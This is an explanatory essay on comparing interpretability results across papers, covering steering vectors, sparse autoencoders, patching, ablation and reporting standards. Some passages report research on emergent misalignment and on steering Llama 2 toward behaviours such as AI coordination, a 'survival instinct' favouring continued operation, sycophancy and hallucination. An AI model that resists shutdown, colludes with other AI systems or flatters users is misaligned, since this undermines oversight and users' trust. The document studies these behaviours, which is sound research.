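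The paper that introduced CPR points out two weaknesses in it. Very high values at some circuit sizes can hide low values at others, and the score gives most of its weight to large circuits. Half of the area lies between the last two sizes, 50% and 100% of the model, while all circuits of up to 10% account for only about a tenth of it. A random order gets about 0.25 from that last interval alone.

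*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes a different problem with CMD: a search method can get a worse score for correctly finding components that work against the right answer. This happens when the method ranks components by the absolute size of their effects, because these components then enter the circuit early and lower f.

Arora and colleagues propose a third score, compactness, which measures how often the circuit prefers the right answer to the wrong one, averaged over the logarithm of circuit size. The score stays between 0 and 1. When circuit sizes run from 0.1% to 100% of the model, the interval from 50% to 100% now has about 10% of the weight. Unlike a logit difference, compactness misses changes too small to reverse the preference.

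### How much loss does a sparse autoencoder recover?

Researchers evaluate SAEs with a ratio that also contains an ablation. They replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them, measure how much the model's loss rises, and compare this with the rise from ablating the same activations:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with SAE) / (ablated loss − original loss)

A score of 100% means the SAE does not increase the loss, and 0% means it increases the loss as much as the ablation does. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.3.

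| Ablation | Ablated loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12 | 8.7/9 = 97% |
| Mean | 6 | 2.7/3 = 90% |

The SAE and the model are the same in both rows. The share that the SAE fails to recover is 0.3 divided by the damage from ablation, so tripling that damage cuts the share from 10% to 3.3%. Optimal ablation would give the lowest score because it does the least damage.

The difference is large enough to reverse a ranking. A better SAE that raises the loss to only 3.15 would recover 95% relative to mean ablation. If one paper reported that figure and another reported 97% for the first SAE relative to zero ablation, the first SAE would look better even though it increases the loss twice as much. Comparing the increases in loss, 0.15 and 0.3, ranks the SAEs correctly, provided that the model and the text are the same.

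Loss recovered also depends on where the SAE is inserted. Ablating the whole residual stream usually raises the loss far more than ablating one MLP, especially if later layers can compensate for the missing MLP. If ablating an MLP raises the loss by only 0.1 and the SAE raises it by 0.05, the SAE recovers 50%, even though it raises the loss by only a sixth as much as the SAE in the table. A low percentage can therefore result from either a poor SAE or a location where ablation barely raises the loss.

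Ablating features in an SAE circuit also requires a choice about how to handle the error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Li and Subramani add the error back and hold it fixed while they set features to zero, so the model with the SAE behaves exactly like the original until they remove a feature. In their Gemma 2 2B experiments, however, the error contained 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22, so more than half of the variation in layer 22's activations would remain even if they removed every feature. Arora and colleagues treat the error as another component that the circuit can include or leave out. A circuit that leaves it out faces a harder test because it has to work without whatever information the SAE missed. The two kinds of feature circuit therefore aren't directly comparable, even if they use the same SAE.

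## Which comparisons between papers are meaningful?

If two results from different papers differ only in their units, a reader can convert one into the other. If they measure the same effect on scales with no published conversion formula, a reader can compare only the effect's direction or the order of several effects. If the interventions were used to answer different questions, the numbers aren't comparable, however similar they look.

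### How to tell the cases apart

Converting a result from one metric to another requires a formula and the value of every quantity in it. For example, converting an SAE's loss recovered into an increase in loss requires the original loss and the ablated loss. If a paper omits either one, readers can't do the conversion until someone measures it.

The logit difference between two answers on one prompt determines the ratio of their probabilities, but an average logit difference over several prompts doesn't determine the average probability. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, and its logit differences in favor of the first answer are 0 and 6 on two prompts. The average difference of 3 would correspond to a probability of 95% for the first answer, but its average probability is 75%.

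Without a conversion, readers can still compare the directions of effects if both scores always rise and fall together. Logit differences and probabilities do so on a single prompt with two possible answers, but averaging over prompts can reverse the ordering of two methods. Suppose the logit differences on two prompts start at 0 and 4. Method A adds 1 on both prompts, while method B adds 3 on the second prompt and nothing on the first. B has the larger average increase in logit difference (1.5 versus 1), but A has the larger average increase in probability (about 12 percentage points versus 1). An ordering is safer if one method is ahead on most prompts. The sign of a contrast within one study, such as a steering vector against a random one, is also safer to compare than a raw score, because both conditions use the same prompts and scoring.

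One way to check whether two studies address the same question is to consider whether different results would mean that one of them contains a mistake. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that adding a vector ignores how much of the behaviour the model already shows. Adding therefore tests the effect of shifting the activation along a direction, while clamping tests what the model does when the activation's component along that direction is set to a given value. The two methods can give different refusal rates without contradicting each other.

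A more striking case comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad advice makes it give harmful answers on unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) extracted a few "persona" directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any such training. Removing them from the activations throughout training reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing them from an already misaligned model while it wrote its answers reduced the share only from 27.9% to 17.7%. Both results can be right, because the first experiment tests whether the model needs the directions to become misaligned, while the second tests whether it still needs them to give misaligned answers after training.

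Nadaf also cites experiments by Drake and Eberstadt. When they pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. When they instead removed the direction, in models of two sizes, misalignment fell. "Suppressing the persona direction" would describe both interventions, although they had opposite effects.

### Two studies of Llama 2 7B Chat

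Few pairs of papers match as closely as those by Panickssery et al. and Raj, who both steered Llama 2 7B Chat on the same seven behaviours and built their vectors the same way.

| | Panickssery and colleagues | Raj | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector scaling | Common norm for all behaviours, value not given | Average norm of the seven vectors at that layer | Probably, if the common norm is also an average |
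| Strength | −1 and 1 | Tuned between −2 and 2 | Unclear, because Raj gives the chosen values only in a figure |
| Layer | 13 | 11 for self-preservation, 12 for sycophancy, 13 for the rest | For five behaviours |
| Token positions | Everything after the user's prompt | Everything from the start of the answer | Nearly |
| Score | Average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour | That answer's share of the two answers' combined probability | Nearly, if other tokens get little probability |
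| Test questions per behaviour | 50, also used to choose the layer | 68 to 300, set aside until the end | No |

The studies probably draw on the same pool of questions. Their question totals match for five behaviours, including refusal (458) and accepting correction (340). For sycophancy and hallucination, Raj has 1,500 questions each, compared with 1,050 in the earlier study.

Using the same model makes the strengths easier to compare. At layer 13 the typical residual norm is roughly the same in both studies, so it cancels:

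dose in one study / dose in the other = α₁m₁ / (α₂m₂)

Here α is the coefficient and m is the common vector norm. If both norms are averages over the seven behaviours, they should be nearly equal, and a reader could compare the coefficients directly. That comparison still lacks the norm that Panickssery and colleagues used and the numerical values of Raj's coefficients.

These are the multiple-choice scores from Panickssery and colleagues:

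| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AI systems | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Accepting correction | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Hallucination | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Refusal | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

Across the seven behaviours and both directions, the average change in the intended direction is 0.218 in the earlier study, about 30% higher than the 0.168 Raj reports for the same model. The two averages are not directly comparable. Raj's average covers 23 settings for 14 combinations of behaviour and direction, so some combinations count more than once. Raj also limited how much ability the model could lose, which may have ruled out stronger settings. Comparing the sizes of the effects would require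 Raj's scores for each behaviour at layer 13 with coefficients of −1 and 1, which Raj shows only as coloured cells in a figure.

The label "survival instinct" also seems to have opposite meanings in the two studies. In Raj, the positive answer favours the model's continued operation, but in the earlier study it seems to favour accepting shutdown, since GPT-4 gave high ratings to answers that did so. Training the model on the positive answers raised GPT-4's rating from 4.75 to 8.86, which suggests that the multiple-choice questions in that study use the same labels as the ratings. Either Raj reversed the labels or one of the descriptions is wrong. An average over both directions wouldn't change much, but a reader comparing the effect of adding the vector could get the sign backwards.

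The two studies' findings about layers can be compared, because layer numbers mean the same thing within one model (provided both studies start counting at the same number). Both found that steering worked best around layers 11 to 13. Panickssery and colleagues warned that their choice of layer might be skewed because they had tried only one strength in each direction at every layer. Raj tried several strengths at nine layers and got the same result, which makes this less of a worry.

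In both studies, subtracting the sycophancy vector also worked better than adding it. In the earlier study, subtracting it lowered sycophancy by 0.15, while adding it also lowered the score, by 0.07. In Raj, subtracting the vector built from questions about language-processing research gave a gain of 0.132 (95% confidence interval 0.090 to 0.174), and adding it gave −0.012 (−0.044 to 0.020). For the vector built from political questions, the gains were 0.038 from subtracting and 0.030 from adding, and only the gain from subtracting was clearly above zero.

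The drop of 0.07 may be noise, since it comes from 50 questions. It could also come from the scoring. If the two answers together had all of the probability without steering and 90% of it with steering, the score would fall from 0.69 to 0.62 even if the preference between them stayed the same. Raj's score would not change in that case.

For free-text answers, only the order of the scores is comparable between papers. Panickssery and colleagues report average sycophancy ratings of 0.26, 0.58 and 1.26 with the vector subtracted, absent and added, on a scale from 0 to 10. (Their main text gives the scale as 1 to 10, but the judge's instructions start at 0.) Raj's averages over four models rise in the same order on a scale from 0 to 4. Dividing by the length of the scale would put unsteered sycophancy at 6% in Panickssery's study and 57% in Raj's, but the studies used different judges, instructions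 and prompts, so the gap is little evidence of a difference between the models.

Both papers also tested Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Adding a sycophancy vector made the answers 0.05 less truthful in the earlier study, and adding a hallucination vector moved them 0.075 toward falsehoods in Raj's. These numbers are hard to compare because the vectors were for different behaviors.

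Ali and colleagues' refusal experiment is a near match. They used the same model and refusal data but added the vector at every token position, including those in the user's question. This can change how the model reads the request as well as how it answers, so even the same effect at the same strength wouldn't show that the two methods are equivalent.

### One set of answers, three rates

Even a single experiment can produce several numbers that seem to conflict. Nadaf added a persona direction to the untouched Qwen model at three layers, at 0.30 times the typical residual norm. A judge model marked which of the 700 answers were both coherent and misaligned. Nadaf computed the share of such answers in three ways, and also the slope of a line fitted to the results at five strengths.

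| Convention | Misaligned at a strength of 0.30 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each question, then over questions, leaving out answers on the subject of the bad advice | 0.454 | 2.21 |
| Average over all answers, with the same exclusion | 0.504 | 2.56 |
| Average over all answers, with no exclusion | 0.583 | 2.97 |

A slope of 2.21 means misalignment rises by about 22 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in strength. The confidence interval for the slope excludes zero under all three conventions, so the conclusion that more steering causes more misalignment holds under each of them. But the size of the slope is no more stable than the rate. From the first row to the last, the slope grows by 34% and the rate by 28%.

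Much of the difference between the first two rows comes from how often the model answered each question. It gave 50 answers to each of eight standard questions and four to each of 75 others. The eight questions are 10% of the questions but 57% of the answers. Given these weights, the steered model was misaligned in an estimated 55% of its answers to the eight questions and 44% of its answers to the rest.

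The rate for a model that became misaligned through training moves the other way, falling from 27.7% to 23.0% when one averages over answers instead of questions. This implies a rate of about 19% on the eight questions and 29% on the others. The implied gap between the two models on the eight questions, 36 points, matches the figure that Nadaf reports. The steered model looks more misaligned than the trained one under both conventions, by a factor of 1.6 when one averages over questions and 2.2 when one averages over answers.

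Readers could convert between these rates if they had the judge's label for every answer, but only the average is published. Nadaf therefore does not compare rates from different experiments, even within the paper, and compares each intervention only with its own control.

### Rerunning a result under every reasonable choice

Multiverse analysis does this kind of check systematically. Researchers list the defensible options for each choice, rerun the analysis with every combination, and look at all the results together. Four layers, three sets of token positions, five strengths and two scores would give 120 combinations, usually called specifications.

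The method comes from psychology. *IPMAN* (2026) describes how Steegen and colleagues introduced it in 2016 by reanalysing a study that linked women's voting preferences to ovulation and relationship status. They varied the definitions of fertility and relationship status and the rules for excluding participants, which gave 210 consistent specifications. Whether the effect was statistically significant depended on these choices, and they found no clear pattern in the results.

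Pinto applied the method to steering, using 56 ways of estimating how the required strength shifts between chat and agent settings. The analysis covers five of the six cases that passed the validity check, because Pinto ran it before adding Gemma 3. In each of the five, at least 52 of the 56 estimates had the same sign. In the case that Pinto excluded because the model's output had broken down, only 14 did. The size of the shift was much less stable than its sign, as was already clear from the estimates based on different types of curve.

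Agreement of this kind shows that a result doesn't depend on the choices the researchers varied, but not that it is statistically reliable, because every specification uses the same data. For Qwen2.5-3B, one of these five cases, nearly all specifications agreed on the sign of the effect. But the estimated shift was −0.2, with a confidence interval from −1.3 to +0.8, so the effect may well be zero.

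The share of specifications that agree depends on how the options are divided, so it isn't a probability. If a choice has two options and only one supports the result, the share is 50%. Splitting the supportive option into three almost identical versions raises it to 75% without adding any evidence. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) states that there is no "correct" multiverse (the set of specifications to run) and that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect. It also warns that a researcher could use AI tools to generate many analyses and pick the most convenient.

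Agreement can also be trivial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits from 7,561 specifications of a circuit search. When the comparison mixed circuits of all sizes, random circuits looked more stable than those from the search. This was an artefact of size, because a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches every component of the model, so all such circuits support the same claim. When two circuits had the same size, those from the search disagreed 27% of the time about which band of layers was mainly responsible for the behaviour, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the search found something real, though not very stable.

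Researchers should also leave out combinations that change the question. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a study of text analysis in the social sciences, kept two types of regression apart because they estimate different quantities. Zero ablation and resampling should likewise be kept apart when they require different circuits, as they do in the compiled model of Miller and colleagues, because an average over both would not answer either question.

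To find out which choices drive the differences in results, researchers often fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cautions that this can misjudge the importance of each choice if the regression misses part of the pattern. This is a risk in steering because a strength that works well at one layer can break the model at another. A regression that gives layer and strength separate, fixed effects would describe both badly.

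### Would a single standard be better?

A good argument against making all papers use the same layer rule, score and kind of corrupted input is that a flaw in any of these choices would affect every result, and repetition would make the error look better established. Suppose two methods each have a 20% chance of producing a convincing false result. If their flaws are independent, both will be wrong only 4% of the time, whereas repeating one flawed method could reproduce the same false result every time.

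Disagreement between analyses is also useful. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI systems given the same data and hypothesis produced many defensible analyses with meaningfully different conclusions. The paper describes this as a danger, because people can report the analysis they like best, but also as a way to discover which undocumented choices matter most.

The argument for using varied methods depends on their having different weaknesses, and it is easy to overestimate how different those weaknesses are. Nadaf tested whether bad advice from four domains has a larger combined effect than its parts would suggest. Subtracting the effect of four separately trained models left 12.6 units, and subtracting the effect of harmless training data left 13.0. Nadaf counts these two controls as a single check because the amounts subtracted were almost the same (115.6 and 115.2).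 Nadaf also tried three ways of editing misalignment out of a trained model's weights. All three failed, but they relied on the same set of directions, so a different set might still work.

The two Llama 2 studies agree on sycophancy, which makes it less likely that a coding error or an unlucky set of test questions explains the result. But they draw their questions from the same pool, so their agreement does little to rule out a peculiarity of that pool, or of Llama 2, as the cause.

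Disagreements between papers are also hard to learn from when several choices change at once. In the free-text test of hallucination, Panickssery and colleagues found that the average rating rose from 2.60 with the vector subtracted to 3.28 without steering and 3.84 with the vector added. Raj found that steering in either direction raised the rating slightly. The two studies used different models, judges, prompts and steering strengths, and any of these could explain the disagreement. If Raj had also run the earlier study's exact settings on Llama 2, the result would have shown whether the original finding could be reproduced.

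## What should a paper report so that others can compare its results?

Many of the comparisons above fail because papers don't report a number that the researchers could easily have measured, such as the norm of a steering vector. In 2026 several groups proposed what interpretability papers should disclose. Most of their proposals also include instructions for running experiments, which are more contentious than disclosure requirements.

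The four rules that Wu, Zhao and Chen applied in their 17-model audit cover both method and reporting. Under these rules, researchers should choose every setting on one set of data and score it on another, and state steering strength as a fraction of the residual norm. They should also test each vector against a control concept and random vectors, and compare scores with those of shuffled or made-up concepts, giving confidence intervals. The rule about strength specifies a method, but a paper that used another scaling and published the norms of both the added vector and the residual stream would give readers the same information. Wu, Zhao and Chen also accept that equal fractions of the residual norm don't guarantee an equal functional dose in different models.

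Méloux and colleagues found that their circuits changed when they resampled the data, and they want papers to report this instability. They recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap between the circuits, along with the spread of their error rates. They tentatively propose a threshold of 0.8 that the overlap should pass. They also want researchers to vary the corrupted input and to say so if a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

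### An audit of ten papers

In *Position*, published in May 2026, Lin and Liu argue that papers should also state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and that a high faithfulness score is no substitute for doing so. For example, if restoring a head brings back "Mary" in the flowers prompt, the patch had an effect. But to conclude that the model normally uses this head to produce "Mary", one also has to assume that the patch didn't activate a pathway that is usually dormant. Lin and Liu call such conditions identification assumptions, a term from econometrics.

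A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. For each core assumption, it should provide a test or a sensitivity analysis, or say what finding would count against the assumption. It should also discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

To show that current papers don't do this, one coder read ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods, and recorded a justification for each judgement.

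| What the coder looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit but without a stated basis, 8 implied |
| Identification assumptions in the main text | No dedicated section; 6 papers discuss them partly, 4 not at all |
| A test that could count against an assumption | None; 3 papers have a partial sensitivity analysis |
| A score such as faithfulness offered in place of assumptions | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no |

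The two papers that kept scores and assumptions apart were both critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and don't claim to estimate how common the problem is. Even if the sample were random, finding no dedicated section in ten papers would be compatible with about a quarter of all papers having one. Some of their coding is also debatable. They don't count Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect-object task as testing an assumption, although Wang and colleagues removed the name-mover heads and found that other heads took over, which looks like a test of whether they had found all the relevant heads. Lin and Liu also fault that study for not engaging with a concern that another paper raised a year later.

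In a larger check, two coders assessed 30 papers and found a dedicated section in none of them. Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust finding, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, and an abstract can hardly show whether the paper contains such a section. In 57% of cases, the coders agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers gave a score instead of stating their assumptions.

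Readers need to know a paper's assumptions to judge its causal claims, so the case for disclosure depends little on how many papers omit them. But a paper could meet all five requests and still not report the residual norm.

### Certified scores and a shared framework

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with uncertainty in the scores themselves. Researchers often look at their results while an experiment runs and stop when the picture seems clear. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of prompts in advance, so it can be too optimistic if they didn't. Asiaee replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with 95% probability, however often the researcher looks. For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest version extends on either side of the average after n prompts by

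b_n = √(log(2/δ_n)/(2n)), with δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²)

The δ_n add up to δ, the total permitted chance of error. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 prompts, b_n is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the corresponding fixed-sample interval. A more elaborate version of the interval is narrower when the scores vary little. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, it reduced the margin to about 0.005, and 357 prompts were enough to certify that a 13-head circuit recovered at least 95% of the clean behaviour.

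To make its results comparable with those of other papers, a paper should state which inputs and which interventions it averaged over. In one experiment, Asiaee compressed a small network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped hidden values between images in both versions and measured how often the two versions agreed. The same two networks agreed 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

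Papers also need to report how they limit scores. Asiaee clips each prompt's patching score to between 0 and 1, so scores of 0.6 and 1.4 average 0.8 instead of 1.0. Asiaee notes that certification improves the estimate of a score but doesn't show that the score captures the right mechanism, so it can't replace the assumptions that Lin and Liu ask for.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, propose evaluating every method on five dimensions:

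- whether importance scores match the measured effects of interventions
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- how stable the finding is
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific
- whether the explanation helps people

Authors would report all five, including the unfavourable results. This would make selective reporting harder, but the formulas leave open several choices that change the numbers. The sufficiency score replaces everything outside a circuit with "reference values" that the framework does not specify, so two papers could follow the framework and still publish sufficiency scores that are not comparable. Loss recovered may use zeros, means or noise as the replacement. Necessity and sufficiency average over prompts before dividing, while the recovery score divides on each pair of prompts first.

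### A minimum list for each intervention

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a checklist that covers whether a paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results (the checklist appears in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, 2025). A paper can do this and still be hard to compare with others. Readers who have the code, the model and the coefficient can repeat the experiment, but they have to run the model to find out how large the intervention was.

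The lists below contain what a reader needs to convert a result, or to see that no conversion is possible. For steering:

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Norm of the steering vector, after any rescaling | A coefficient has no length without it |
| Residual norm at that layer, with the tokens and type of average | Gives the size of the change relative to the activation |
| Layer, numbering convention and fraction of depth | "Layer 16" can mean two different layers, and models differ in depth |
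| Token positions | No formula converts between steering one token and steering all of them |
| Results at every strength tested | One strength can't separate how soon a vector works from how well it can work |
| Disturbance of the output, with reference prompts and number of tokens | Allows comparison at equal KL divergence and shows collateral damage |
| Selection objective, limits and grid | The same curve gives different "best" strengths under different rules |
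| Data used for choosing and for scoring | The best of many scores on the same data is too high on average |

Researchers should report the residual norm of the exact model they steered. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, used coefficients of 40 to 60 in a Qwen model stored in 4-bit precision, where the residual norm was about 430. The paper gives a norm of about 50 for models in 16-bit precision and attributes the difference to the compression. That would be surprising, since compressed weights are meant to approximate the originals, and Wu, Zhao and Chen found similar steering effects at 8 and 16 bits in a 32-billion-parameter model. Whatever the cause, readers can calculate from the reported norm that the coefficients added 9% to 14% of it, a moderate strength.

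When activation norms vary as little as they do in the four main models of Dalili and colleagues, the mean and median norms should be close. The norm of the average activation, which Venhoff and colleagues used, can still be much smaller than either.

The ratio of the added vector's length to the residual norm measures the size of the intervention and also helps predict its damage. In Raj's experiments, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.82 with how much steering worsened the prediction of ordinary text.

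*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a good way to report the strength curve. The researchers check at each strength whether the text is still coherent, then classify the response as steady growth, breakdown, or a switch to another behaviour while the text is still coherent.

For patching:

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| The corrupted input, with examples, or the noise level relative to the embeddings | It determines which information the experiment can detect |
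| Direction, and which layers and positions the researchers patch together | Restoring and destroying a signal answer different questions |
| Metric, including any clipping | The same patch can score 0.50 in logits and 0.91 in probability |
| Clean, corrupted and patched values before normalisation | Lets readers recompute the score and spot denominators near zero |

It is easy to misread whether an experiment corrupts a component in a clean run or restores it in a corrupted run, because papers use the same words for both. Méloux and colleagues define a component's effect as the change from corrupting it, but note that several of the methods they build on usually measure the effect of restoring it.

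For ablation:

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Replacement value, and the prompts and positions behind any average | An average keeps whatever its source prompts have in common |
| Unit, and whether the researchers removed it or kept only it | Scores from keeping a circuit depend much more on the replacement value |
| Floor (score with everything ablated) and ceiling (score of the full model) | 87% of the full model's score can become 94% after subtracting the floor |
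| Whether they averaged or divided first | The same two prompts can give 89% or 137.5% |

Ideally, authors would also publish the values for each prompt, which would let readers try both orders of averaging.

### A filled-in example

Suppose researchers steer an invented chat model with 32 layers toward politeness.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Vector norm | 8, not rescaled |
| Residual norm | 40, the mean over all tokens of 500 unsteered answers (the norm of the average activation is 25) |
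| Layer | 15, counting from 0; depth 15/31 = 0.48 |
| Token positions | Every token of the answer |
| Output disturbance | KL divergence per token, averaged over 16 tokens on 100 neutral prompts |
| Selection objective | Most polite answers with at most 5% incoherent, at the strengths below |
| Data | 200 questions for choosing the strength, 400 others for the results below |

The selection questions led them to a strength of 2. On the other 400 questions, they found:

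| Strength in vector lengths | Length added | Share of residual norm | Polite answers | KL per token (nats) | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.10 | 27% | 0.004 | 1% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.20 | 44% | 0.016 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 12 | 0.30 | 62% | 0.040 | 2% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.40 | 74% | 0.080 | 4% |
| 3 | 24 | 0.60 | 70% | 0.300 | 22% |

A paper that scales its vectors to length 1 would report the chosen strength as 16. One that divides by the mean residual norm would report 16/40 = 0.40, and one that divides by the norm of the average activation would report 16/25 = 0.64.

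If another study steers the same model at 0.20 of the mean residual norm, the right comparison is the 44% in the third row, not the headline figure of 74%. If that study capped incoherent answers at 2%, the reader can apply the same limit here, which gives a strength of 1.5 and 62% polite answers.

The table also helps with KL budgets. Suppose another paper matches its vectors at "0.1 nats over 16 tokens". If this is a total, it is about 0.006 nats per token. KL grows roughly with the square of the strength at first, so the matching strength is

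√(0.00625/0.016) ≈ 0.6

and about 31% of answers would be polite. If the 0.1 is an average per token, the matching strength is slightly above 2 and the share is about 74%. The reader still has to ask the other authors which they meant, but can see how much depends on the answer.

Readers can also work out the potency, meaning the strength needed to reach half the largest gain. The largest gain is 54 percentage points, and steering reaches half of that at a strength of about 1.1, or 0.22 of the residual norm.

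Readers still can't convert the strength to standard deviations without knowing the spread of activations along the vector. They also can't predict from the table what would happen if the researchers steered only the last token of the question, or used 0.40 of the norm in another model.

### Cost, timing and the choice of method

Most items on the steering list take little extra work to report. Measuring the residual norm takes one pass over some unsteered text, and researchers who search over strengths have already computed most of the curve across strengths. Testing stability takes more compute, since 100 resampled datasets require 100 circuit searches. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that evaluating all five of their dimensions may be prohibitively expensive for large studies, especially with human participants. A minimum standard should probably make such tests optional, with authors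 stating which ones they didn't run.

Software can do some of the work of checking the reports. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that fills in yes-or-no checklists for interpretability studies and gives a reason for each answer. In one example, the study's documentation said that a circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit reached −4.2% of the baseline performance.

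Another objection is that the field is too young for standards. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, agree that good experimental practice is still unclear, but think that researchers have enough experience to start writing guidelines. They want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and don't want them treated as a definitive test of quality. To explain the urgency, they cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right and that their methods had made them incomparable.

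Two of the precedents they cite are different kinds of standard. MIAME, a 2001 standard in biology, lists the minimum information a paper should give about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. High Integrity C++ is a set of rules for writing reliable software. Like MIAME, the lists above specify what to report, so a researcher could still use zero ablation, mean ablation or a new method, as long as the paper describes it.

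Requiring papers to name the replacement value they used in an ablation doesn't assume that there is a single correct ablation, and it excludes no legitimate questions. A rule that everyone must use resampling would exclude some, because the replacement value partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues showed.

A reporting list can still become outdated, because it reflects the methods its authors had in mind. "Vector norm" has no meaning for two of the baselines in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, which move an activation part of the way toward a transformed version of itself, T(h). If λ is the fraction of the way, the displacement relative to the activation is

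ρ = λ‖T(h) − h‖/‖h‖

Authors of such methods could report ρ instead, and a sensible standard would allow it.

Authors may also fill in a required section without thinking. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions from boilerplate. The risk is lower for reported numbers, since anyone with access to the model can check, for example, whether its residual norm is 40.

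Even complete reports don't make different experiments equivalent. When Asiaee restored three name-mover heads in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small, the average recovery score was 0.964. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from the same model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Both results can be right because one experiment restored heads and the other removed them, so more precise measurements wouldn't bring the figures closer together. A reader who saw both figures labelled only "the effect of the name movers" might think that one of the studies was wrong.
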